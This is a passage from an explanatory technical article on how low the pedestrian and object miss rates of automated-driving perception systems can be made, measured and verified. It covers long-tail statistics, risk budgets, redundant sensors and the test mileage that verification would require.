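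| α | Unseen share at 1 million | Unseen share at 100 million | Observations needed to reach 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 1 million |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1 billion |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 1.6% | 100 trillion |

Nobody knows α for the objects on public roads, and it depends on what counts as a type. Strollers soon become familiar if they all count as one type, but if a stroller at night, in rain, half hidden by a car is a separate type, most types will never enter the log. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh measured this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), using motion sensors worn by people doing everyday activities. They divided 14 activities by the sensor's angle and the intensity of the movement, which produced 78 types from the same data. With even finer divisions, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples. A figure like 4% therefore depends on both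 the log and how it is sorted, and it is useful only if the types match the differences that make a detector fail.

### Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling

Counting failures instead of objects avoids much of this difficulty. In 2018, Koopman, the safety engineer who compared the long tail to a lottery, argued that a heavy tail of surprises could prevent testing and repair from ever making a car safe enough, a limit he called the heavy tail safety ceiling. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

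The first car can encounter 100 kinds of surprise, each of which happens once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, it encounters each about ten times, and with luck, the engineers fix them all.

The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each of which happens once every 100 billion miles on average, so it meets one about every million miles. In a billion miles of testing, it meets only about 1% of them. If the engineers fix all of those, the car will still meet a surprise about every 1.01 million miles.

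Both cars meet about 1,000 surprises during the test, so the engineers have to check how often surprises repeat to tell which kind of car they have. In the first car's log, almost every surprise appears several times, so by Good and Turing's formula the chance that the next surprise is new is near zero. In the second car's log, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises appear only once, so the chance is about 99%. A company that kept such a log could therefore test whether the ceiling applies to its own cars, if it could tell when two surprises have the same cause.

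The heavy-tail ceiling is a hypothesis. Koopman himself put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one slide, and his *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues only that such a tail "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) proved that the chance of meeting a new type of failure never rises during testing and eventually falls to zero, assuming that the system's possible outputs are countable and that the tasks keep coming from the same distribution. But they also note that however long a test runs, a heavy enough tail would leave the chance near 100%. More testing therefore helps eventually, but not necessarily within a company's lifetime.

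Koopman restated the argument in 2026, after robotaxis had covered far more miles. He now describes edge cases as practically infinite, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. In the 2018 example, the engineers fixed every surprise the car met, but he now adds that retraining may fail to fix a known problem. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. In his view, companies need to catch only enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, but he thinks that is "easily a decade away", if it can happen at all.

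He also points out that robotaxi companies already rely on remote staff to help cars through unfamiliar situations. A car requests this help when it detects something and its software can't determine how to respond, so an object it fails to detect won't trigger a request.

### Roads and labels change

The proof that new failures eventually run out assumes that the distribution of what cars encounter stays fixed, but it changes as manufacturers bring out new kinds of scooter, cities redesign their streets, and companies move their cars to places with different weather. If objects too new to be in the training data make up 0.1% of encounters at any given time, the unseen share can't fall below 0.1%, however many old recordings a company has. The actual share depends on how quickly the company collects examples and retrains its detectors, so this limit isn't fixed.

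*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists several other sources of error. The sensors on a working car may be misaligned, or calibrated differently from those that recorded the training data. Labellers make mistakes, disagree when an object is far away or partly hidden, and may also interpret the classes differently. The paper defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a rider nor a vehicle occupant, which leaves a labeller to decide whether a child in a stroller counts.

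A missing label in the training data teaches the network to treat a pedestrian as background. If the label is missing from a test image, detecting the pedestrian counts as a false alarm, and missing the pedestrian doesn't count as an error. Labellers and detectors both tend to miss small, dark and half-hidden people, so measured recall will probably be too high for the people who are hardest to detect. Czarnecki and Salay don't measure how common labelling errors are. Labellers can make fewer errors, for example by checking an image against later frames in which the pedestrian is closer.

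### Do better models escape the argument?

One objection is that detectors don't need an example of every type. A network trained on hundreds of strollers will usually find a model of stroller it has never encountered. Pal and colleagues split a system's accuracy into a familiar part and an unfamiliar part, and the same can be done with its misses. If B is the share of objects that are of new types,

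miss rate = (1 − B) × (miss rate on familiar types) + B × (miss rate on new types)

Suppose the unseen share, B, is 4%, and a detector misses 0.1% of objects of familiar types and 10% of objects of new types. Its overall miss rate is about 0.5%, and new types account for four-fifths of the misses. If it missed both at the same rate, B would not affect the overall miss rate.

The evidence so far suggests that detectors do generalise, but much less reliably than they recognise what they were trained on. Jiang and colleagues found that recall was strongly correlated with an object's rarity, even for a detector trained on every human label they had. The detectors in the CODA tests, which date from 2021 or earlier, found at most a quarter of unfamiliar objects.

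A second objection is that very large models will shrink the tail. Sofas are rare on highways but common in internet pictures, so a model trained on billions of captioned pictures already has many examples. FOMO-3D, the detector that uses such a model, scored more than twice as high on rare classes as a version trained only on driving images. This weakens Koopman's argument, which assumes that engineers learn about each surprise by encountering it on the road. But far fewer internet pictures show a sofa as a car's camera would record it, lying on unlit asphalt 85 metres away.

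More data may also bring smaller and smaller gains. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, analyse a simple network that learns from common and rare examples together. A rare example with probability p appears about pT times in T training steps, and each appearance pushes the network in the right direction. The common examples have more than one correct answer, so they push the network in random directions, which adds noise proportional to √T. The rare example's pushes outweigh this noise only when T is large compared with 1/p², so an example ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training.

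With a power-law tail, the error in their model falls as T^(−(1−α)/2), using the same α as before. That exponent is half the one for the unseen share, so for α = 0.8, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 billion times as much data, compared with 100,000 times as much for the unseen share.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for object detection. The noise comes from situations with several correct answers, such as whether to merge now or later, while whether a stroller is present has only one. The network in the analysis also has only one hidden layer and learns from artificial data. Mobileye published the piece to argue against relying on ever more data for end-to-end driving, and ends it by promoting its own approach. The analysis still gives a good reason to doubt that ten times as much data will reduce misses tenfold.

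The best way to handle the long tail of rare objects is to detect them by shape, since a car doesn't need to identify an object to avoid it. A system that measures shape can treat thousands of object types as one, "something solid in the road". But a small, distant object produces nearly the same readings as the road, so overlapping evidence still limits what the system can detect.

### Can a threshold come with a guarantee?

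Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach a guarantee to the output of any model. One of them, conformal risk control, lets a developer choose a miss rate in advance and then meet it, which appears to refute the argument that no detector can find everything.

The developer first collects n labelled objects that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and runs the detector on them. The developer then picks the highest confidence threshold for which

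(calibration objects missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

With 999 calibration objects and a target of 1%, (misses + 1)/1,000 can be no more than 1%, so the detector may miss at most 9 of the 999. The added 1 is for the next object, which the developer must assume the detector could miss. On average, the chance of missing that next object is then no more than 1%. The same method works for other losses that shrink as the threshold drops, such as the share of pedestrians missed in each frame.

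The guarantee holds only for misses. Lowering the threshold to meet the target also raises the false-alarm rate, which the method doesn't limit. The method picks a point on the trade-off curve between misses and false alarms but doesn't improve the curve. In the example with two bell curves 4 apart, it could deliver one miss in a million, but with false alarms on 77% of empty stretches.

A very low target also requires a lot of data. Even if the detector misses nothing in the calibration set, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration objects. With fewer, the detector can keep the guarantee only by reporting an object everywhere.

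The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that any order of the calibration objects and the next object must be equally likely, as with cards in a shuffled deck. A calibration set recorded in Phoenix in summer doesn't meet this condition for a car in Boston in winter. Treating consecutive frames as separate examples also violates it, because 100 frames of one stroller are closer to one example than to 100. Pal and colleagues similarly say that a conformal guarantee holds only if the calibration set represents the conditions in which the system operates.

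Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all objects, and a rare class hardly affects the average. Suppose a car encounters 9,900 people on foot and 100 wheelchair users. If it misses 50 of each, its overall miss rate is 1%, which meets a 1% target, but it has missed half of the wheelchair users and only 0.5% of the people on foot. Pal and colleagues warn that a conformal method can meet its overall target while its errors concentrate in poorly covered regions.

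A developer can fix this by calibrating each class separately. A 1% target for wheelchair users would require at least 99 of them in the calibration set, and a target of one in a million would require a million. The car also can't choose a threshold by class for an object it hasn't yet detected. It could protect every class by applying the lowest threshold to everything, but this would cause more false alarms for all classes. Developers also can't calibrate for a type of object that nobody has thought to list.

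### How high is the floor?

Larger models, class-free detection and conformal methods reduce or control misses, but none can tell identical sensor readings apart or detect a child hidden behind a van. The miss rate therefore can't reach zero. Rare cases and changing roads cause further misses, however much data a company can realistically collect, though more data and faster retraining can reduce these misses. The lowest possible miss rate has to be measured, because these arguments don't establish it.

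Researchers have tried to estimate the Bayes error directly, without building the best possible model. They label each image with a probability instead of a yes or no. If an image patch has a 90% chance of being a pedestrian, even the best rule will be wrong about such patches 10% of the time, and averaging these error rates over all the images gives the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) points out that earlier methods of this kind need the true probabilities, which "only an oracle would know". Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the images in the dataset. And since a Bayes error of 0.05% can go with a 39% miss rate, a carmaker couldn't use the estimate to work out how many pedestrians its cars will miss.

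The lowest achievable rate of hazardous misses also depends on how and where the car drives. A robotaxi that keeps to 40 km/h, stays off the road in heavy rain and slows down beside parked vans will have fewer hazardous misses than the same car on an unlit highway. A company can lower the rate further by accepting more false alarms, if its cars respond to weak detections by slowing down gently instead of braking hard.

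Human drivers can't reduce their miss rate to zero either. They can't see through vans, they overlook people in dark clothing, and they meet things they have never encountered before. A miss rate above zero is therefore not in itself a reason to keep automated cars off the road. A regulator can't reasonably demand zero misses, and has to ask whether a car misses one encounter in a thousand or one in a billion.

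## How low must the miss rate be, and can redundant sensors achieve it?

Missing one stroller in a thousand may be acceptable or far too many, depending on how often strollers get in a car's way and how much harm a collision does. For any type of object,

deaths per mile = encounters per mile × chance of a hazardous miss × chance of death after a hazardous miss

Here is an illustrative case with invented numbers. A company decides that missed strollers may cause at most one death per 10 billion miles, or 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Its cars have one stroller encounter every 100,000 miles, and 10% of hazardous misses are fatal. The highest miss rate it can accept is

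10⁻¹⁰ / (10⁻⁵ × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴

or one hazardous miss in 10,000 encounters. If the cars worked near playgrounds and had ten times as many stroller encounters, they could miss only one in 100,000. If they drove slowly enough that only 1% of hazardous misses were fatal, they could miss one in 1,000, and they would also have more time to detect each stroller.

Salay and colleagues treat the total as a risk budget and divide it among the situations in which a perception error could cause a crash. For a stopped car ahead, they estimated about one hazardous miss in 10,000 encounters, the same rate as in the stroller case. But they assumed that the vehicle meets a stopped car at every intersection, intersections are 500 metres apart, and every hazardous miss ends in a crash. The vehicle would therefore crash once every 3,100 miles, while the company's cars would have a hazardous miss with a stroller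 only once in a billion miles. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but they show that a miss rate low enough for strollers can be far too high for stopped cars.

Engineers also need to know which errors are hazardous in each situation. Salay and colleagues pair each driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash. A car waiting to turn left across traffic may crash if it fails to detect an oncoming car, or misjudges that car's position over several frames and so gets its speed wrong. Czarnecki and Salay say a requirement should state, for each situation, how far away and how quickly the car must detect something, and how much uncertainty is acceptable.

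The budget also needs a share for situations that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues cite an American list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% for unlisted situations. However, the list describes crashes by human drivers, and automated cars may crash in other ways.

### Targets for the whole vehicle

The stroller budget has to come out of a target for all deaths, and published targets differ by a factor of a hundred.

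Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who all worked at Mobileye, argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* for a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving. They put the rate for human drivers at one death per million hours and assume that society will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer. Aviation standards and the fatality rate of airbags inspired the target, which they compare to the chance of a wing coming off an aircraft in flight. They give no evidence about what people would actually accept. Their figure for human drivers also looks too high. At their assumed average speed of 30 mph, it equals one death per 30 million miles, while the US rate is a little over one per 100 million miles.

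The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is a hundred times less strict. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) uses another estimate of the human rate, an upper bound of one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres.

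The table converts the hourly figures using a speed of 30 mph. The last column gives the stroller miss rate that each figure would allow if strollers were allotted 1% of the total and the other numbers were the same as in the illustrative case.

| Figure | Deaths per billion miles | Hazardous misses allowed per stroller encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | 33 | 1 in 3,000 |
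| Human drivers, US rate | About 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human drivers, 2021 estimate (fatal accidents) | 6 | 1 in 16,000 |
| EU indicative figure | 3 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Target of 10⁻⁹ per hour | 0.03 | 1 in 3 million |

The safety model behind the 10⁻⁹ target excludes some deaths. It aims to prevent only crashes that the automated car causes, and it lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly step into the road. Counting those deaths as well would make the target even harder to meet.

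### What one safety case requires

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Companies rarely publish theirs in full. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system they built as a public example. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on country roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

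Under its requirements, SMIRK's detector may miss pedestrians within 50 metres in up to 7% of frames. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it must detect a pedestrian within 80 metres in at least four frames. It may raise at most one false alarm per 1,000 images.

The 7% limit isn't directly comparable to 1 in 10,000, because it applies to frames instead of encounters and SMIRK assists a human driver. The limit on false alarms is much stricter because the team reasoned that the driver can brake if SMIRK misses someone, but has no chance to counteract sudden braking for nothing. A robotaxi has no driver to catch its misses. The team took the matching requirement of 93% accuracy from an example in published guidance on machine-learning safety, not from a budget of deaths, and then checked by testing that it suited SMIRK.

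The sequence rule is the stricter of the two limits on misses. If a detector missed 7% of frames, and each miss were independent of the others, about 4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more misses. To keep that share below 1%, the detector could miss only about 3% of frames.

On the final test images, the detector missed the pedestrian in 0.18% of frames showing one within 50 metres, but it raised twice as many false alarms as the requirements allow. SMIRK therefore has a "safety cage", a second network that rejects images unlike those in the training data. The cage cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it increased missed frames within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, or 3.2%. More than 90% of the extra misses involved one simulated figure, a male construction worker, and the training images contained no construction workers. In the full system, anything the cage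 rejects once stays rejected, so a single error can make the system ignore a person for the rest of the encounter.

The safety case concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but neither version meets them as written. Without the cage, SMIRK raises too many false alarms. With the cage, 2.3% of five-frame sequences contain two or more misses, while the written requirement allows only 1%. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because their test tables allow 3%.

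In simulated tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres from the car. These results are encouraging, but 25 encounters are too few to distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000.

### From missed frames to missed people

A detector with a high miss rate per frame can still have a low miss rate per encounter, because each encounter spans many frames. At 40 km/h, the car in the stopped-car example takes about 1.2 seconds to go from 35 metres away, its comfortable stopping distance, to 22 metres away, its shortest stopping distance. In that time, a detector running at 10 frames per second has at least ten chances to find a stroller. If it misses the stroller in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one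 in 10 billion.

Trackers usually wait for several detections before they treat an object as real, which reduces false alarms. If the tracker needs three detections, the car fails to register the stroller when the detector misses it in at least eight of the ten frames. The chance of that is about 1 in 2.7 million, still far below the company's limit of 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that the detector never finds 0.1% of strollers in any frame, perhaps because they have unusual shapes or covers. If q is the share it never finds, p is its miss rate per frame for the others, and n is the number of frames,

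chance of missing a stroller in every frame = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

With q = 0.001, the miss rate per encounter is 1 in 1,000, ten times the company's limit, and improving p cannot lower it. The change is hard to notice in an ordinary test because the miss rate per frame rises only from 10.0% to 10.1%, even though the miss rate per encounter becomes 10 million times higher.

Missed frames clustered strongly in the SMIRK results. Within 80 metres, the detector without the cage missed 0.14% of frames. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more. The measured share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. With the cage, the detector missed 2.0% of frames, and the share of sequences with two or more misses was about six times what independence would give. In both cases, the share of these sequences was close to the share of missed frames,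 as happens when misses come in long runs.

The cause of an error determines whether it repeats. Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but a car whose surface reflects laser light poorly can produce the same error in every frame. They therefore propose separate calculations for typical and unusual cars. A tracker helps little with a persistent miss, because it can keep tracking a stroller through missed frames only after the detector has found it.

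### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor of a different kind may detect an object that the first would miss in every frame. For example, lidar can detect a dark stroller on an unlit road when a camera can't. If two sensors each have a hazardous miss in 1 encounter in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss in 1 encounter in a million.

A common-cause failure is one condition that makes several sensors fail together. Reliability engineers often assume that some share β of each sensor's misses has such a cause. If each sensor misses a fraction m of encounters,

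chance that both miss = β × m + ((1 − β) × m)²

With m = 10⁻³ and β = 1%, this gives about 10⁻⁵ from the shared causes and 10⁻⁶ from coincidence, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ in total. The table shows the results for other values of β, assuming that each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 and that the shared causes affect every sensor.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two sensors all miss | Three sensors all miss |
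|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a third sensor makes the system miss objects a thousand times less often if the sensors' misses have no common cause, but only about 10% less often if 1% of them do.

The company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 could meet it with two of these sensors if less than about 10% of their misses had a common cause. Two of them couldn't meet a limit of 1 in 3 million, because even fully independent misses would coincide once in a million encounters. Two sensors that each missed only 1 in 10,000 could meet that limit if no more than about 0.3% of their misses had a common cause.

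Misses can also coincide because bad conditions make every sensor less reliable at the same time. Suppose that 5% of encounters happen in heavy rain, and that each of two sensors misses 20% of people in heavy rain and 0.1% otherwise. If their misses are independent in any given weather, both sensors miss about 1 person in 500, nearly all of them in the rain. Multiplying their average miss rates, about 1.1% each, would give 1 in 8,300, which is too low because the misses are not independent overall. Engineers therefore have to measure the miss rates separately for each condition before multiplying them.

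They also have to multiply per-encounter rates. Squaring an hourly failure rate is meaningless, because the result changes if the rate is per minute or per mile instead.

### Do real sensors miss the same things?

Researchers have published very little about how often a real camera, lidar and radar miss the same object. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* studied a much simpler version of the problem using 3D-MNIST, a set of three-dimensional handwritten digits. It gave separate networks flat views of the same digit from different directions, to stand in for different sensors. The networks' errors were still correlated, though less so than when they all used the same view. A photograph and a radar echo differ far more than two views of a digit, so we can't infer much about cars from the size of the effect. But the result is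 a good reason not to assume that networks make independent errors just because they use different data.

Tests of single sensors suggest which misses are likely to coincide. Camera and lidar detectors both miss more when something blocks the view, so a parked car can make both miss the same object. Both also have more difficulty with small, distant objects. Darkness is less likely to make every sensor fail, since the one SUV in the IIHS tests that used only radar did as well in the dark as in daylight.

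Sensors can also fail together because of software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that combining sensors works well when sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps measuring distance, but may not work when a software fault corrupts or delays the data before the car combines them. For example, if the camera feed freezes, the software may compare a new radar reading with an old image. The paper also warns that when outside disturbances combine with worn or misaligned sensors, the effects can look like ordinary clutter, so the software may accept false or misplaced objects as real.

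Shared training data could also cause the camera and lidar networks to miss the same object. If both are trained on the same recordings, a type of stroller absent from them is new to both networks. A method that looks for anything solid, without needing to classify it, avoids this problem, at least for objects that rise far enough above the road.

### Combining the sensors

Two sensors reduce misses only if the car acts when either one reports an object. The car then misses a person only if both sensors do, but it also gets the false alarms of both. If the car acts only when both sensors agree, it has far fewer false alarms but misses anything that either sensor misses. If each sensor independently misses 1 in 1,000 people, the car would then miss about 1 in 500. With three such sensors, the car can act when any two agree. It then misses about 3 in a million, if the misses are independent,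 and also ignores false alarms that only one sensor raises.

The number of sensors on a car doesn't show how much redundancy it has, because a system may ignore an object that one of its sensors misses. SMIRK's radar has to detect an object on a collision course before its camera checks whether the object is a person, so a failure of either sensor can prevent braking. The late-fusion detector that scored best on rare classes also discards anything that only the camera finds.

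Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, propose adding a simple monitor instead of a second full detection system. The monitor builds an occupancy grid from lidar points and compares it with the main system's list of objects. If a cell is probably occupied but no listed object covers it, the monitor flags a possible miss. It also checks whether each object's motion is physically plausible, since a car that appears to jump sideways probably indicates an error. The planning software can then make worst-case assumptions about the object.

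The monitor is simple enough to run on hardware certified for safety functions, and its lidar check doesn't depend on training examples of strollers. But it removes points on the ground, so it may miss low debris. If the main system uses the same lidar, a lidar fault can affect both. Buerkle and colleagues used a simulator to test how well the monitor detects wrong positions and speeds, so the results don't show how many real misses it would catch. They also consider it an open question whether engineers can build two full systems that are equally good and different enough to fail separately. They think the weaker one often determines how the whole car performs.

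Another kind of monitor identifies conditions in which the detector is unreliable. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained one on records of when a detector made mistakes. It groups similar conditions, such as a city street in clear daylight with a given image contrast, and learns which groups tend to produce errors. People can read the resulting rules and use them in a safety case. Salvi and colleagues report that, on the driving data they tested, their monitor improved safety more than other recent monitors did while still letting the car operate.

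This approach could help most with common causes related to weather. In the rain example, the two sensors together miss 1 person in 500. If the car stopped driving in heavy rain, they would miss 1 in a million, with no change to either sensor. But the company couldn't run its cars when it rained hard.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's use cameras, lidar and radar. Supporters of the camera-only approach argue that people drive mainly by sight, so images must contain enough information to drive safely. Cameras are also cheap, which lets a company put them on millions of cars and collect many more recordings of rare objects. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which one to rely on when their readings conflict.

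The comparison with people shows only that cameras with good enough software might match human drivers, not that they could meet a target a hundred or a thousand times stricter. The argument about data is stronger, because a larger fleet encounters more kinds of stroller. But more recordings can't restore information that a camera fails to capture on an unlit road. Overlapping cameras protect against a broken or dirty lens, but darkness and fog affect all of them.

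Disagreement between sensors, which Musk raised, is a real engineering problem. Adding a component can increase misses, as SMIRK's safety cage shows. In principle, though, extra readings can't make the best possible detector worse, because it could ignore them. Disagreement is therefore a reason to combine sensors carefully, but it doesn't by itself justify leaving one out.

Supporters of using several types of sensor also disagree about how to combine their data. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) criticises the common practice of merging camera, radar and lidar data into one channel. If mud covers the camera lens, software designed to use all three may not work properly with the other two. The paper recommends separate subsystems instead, such as one that could operate safely with only radar and lidar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues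 likewise want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object, which would make each subsystem easier to test.

Combining the sensors' data improves detection, as late fusion did for rare classes, so keeping them separate loses that gain. But much of the gain came from classifying objects correctly, and a backup subsystem mainly needs to detect that something solid is in the way. A car could merge its sensors for normal driving and keep a simpler, separate lidar or radar channel to detect objects the merged system misses.

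Systems with lidar score higher on benchmarks, but the scores don't settle the dispute. On nuScenes, late fusion with lidar scored almost twice as high as the camera-only SemLT3D. The scoring penalises errors in distance, which cameras measure less accurately, so the gap overstates how many more objects the camera-only system misses. A more useful comparison would count how often lidar or radar detected a person in time to brake when the cameras did not. Companies whose cars carry all three sensors could work this out from their own recordings.

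## How can such a low miss rate be measured?

A detector that misses a stroller in one of every 10,000 encounters will complete most tests without a miss, but so will one that misses one in 1,000, unless the test is long. Testers therefore need a very large number of encounters and a way to find out about objects the car didn't detect.

### The rule of three

Suppose the true miss rate per encounter is p and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance falls below 5%, a tester with a clean record can rule out a miss rate of p or higher with 95% confidence. Solving for p gives

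highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit in the stroller example is one hazardous miss in 10,000 encounters. To show that a detector meets it, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter per 100,000 miles, that takes 3 billion miles. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would contain about 2,000 encounters at that rate. Even with no misses, those encounters would show only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 670.

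One miss raises the requirement from 30,000 encounters to about 47,000, and two misses raise it to 63,000. A detector has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

Benchmark tests contain far fewer examples of rare classes. If a detector finds all 40 strollers in a test set, its miss rate could still be as high as 7%. If it misses 2 of the 40, its measured miss rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%. A second detector that misses 6 of another 40 strollers has a 95% interval from 6% to 30%. The two intervals overlap, so the second detector may be no worse than the first.

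### How many miles would it take?

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same kind of reasoning to whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND. They used the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the test miles needed for 95% confidence.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
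|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure in the second row is much larger than the one in the first because a precise estimate needs many failures. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. The figure in the third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement in the death rate. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

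Google's cars had driven only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock did their analysis. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Waymo has since driven more than enough miles for the injury and crash columns, but not for the deaths column. Under the rule of three, the stricter target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour requires 3 billion hours without a death, or 90 billion miles at 30 mph.

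These tests also can't measure how well a car detects strollers in particular. If missed strollers cause 1% of a car's deaths, the car could miss ten times as many and its death rate would rise by only 9%.

### Does testing the sensors separately help?

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how much data a direct test of perception would need. It starts from German traffic deaths in 2019 and multiplies by a series of factors, several of them chosen by judgement.

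| Assumption | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident caused by a human driver | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Factor for statistical confidence (95% or 99.99%) | 3 | 9.2 |
| How much safer than people the car must be | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the accepted risk allotted to perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| **Resulting test distance** | **15 billion km** | **23 trillion km** |

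They also assumed that testers need one labelled frame every 10 metres in the best case and every metre in the worst, which gives between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion frames. Labelling even the smaller number by hand at German wages would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

Testing redundant sensors separately could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a car acts when either of two sensors reports a stroller, and their misses are independent. If each sensor misses 1 in 100 strollers, the pair misses 1 in 10,000. A tester can confirm that rate with about 370 miss-free encounters per sensor, instead of 30,000 for the pair. In Gottschalk and colleagues' best case, the same approach reduces the number of frames needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million. It works only if each sensor's software can trigger a detection by itself, so it doesn't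 help with a network that merges the signals early.

The saving shrinks quickly if the misses are correlated, as they are when some share a cause. In the stroller example, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the combined miss rate to 1 in 5,000. The company could make up for that with slightly better sensors, but correlation matters more when the target miss rate is lower. In the best case for perception as a whole, a correlation of 0.01 raises the number of frames required from 52 million to 36.9 billion.

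Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of ordinarily trained networks that classified the same small images, and about 0.25 between networks that were shown a digit from different angles. They estimate that correlations like these would reduce the data needed by a factor of ten at most. Real cameras and lidars may be less correlated, but a company would have to prove it. In the stroller example, showing that the correlation is low enough would take about 38,000 encounters, more than testing the pair directly. Joint misses are as rare as the failures that the direct test counts, so testing the sensors separately avoids the long test only if engineers have other reasons to believe that the sensors fail independently.

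### Who knows what the car missed?

A car's log lists what the car detected, so a stroller it missed leaves no entry. Testers need a separate record of what was on the road, and they usually rely on human labels. Labelling is slow. According to *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), people spent about 7,937 hours labelling the nuScenes dataset, or more than 1,400 hours for each hour of driving.

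Human labels also leave things out. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected the labels on 97 KITTI images, which raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955. Of the 430 added boxes, 425 marked cars, most of which were far away, heavily hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a similar check of KITTI's pedestrians, which found 228 with no label and 156 with inaccurate boxes. That check included small and distant people whom the original rules let labellers skip. The researchers estimated that about 0.5% of pedestrians were still unlabelled afterwards.

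A labelling error of 0.5% can hide most of a detector's misses. Suppose a test includes 10,000 pedestrians and the labellers overlook 50 of them. The detector misses 40 of those 50, because the same people are hard for both to spot, and 10 others. Only the 10 labelled pedestrians are counted as misses, so the measured miss rate is about 0.1% instead of the true 0.5%.

Wrong labels are easier to deal with than missing ones. *AutoVDC* (2025) describes an automatic checker that found 39 wrong labels in a KITTI test set, including boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera. A detector that reports nothing there appears to have missed something, but a good detector has few apparent misses, so people can check every one. A pedestrian whom both the labellers and the detector overlooked won't be among those apparent misses, so this check can't catch the error.

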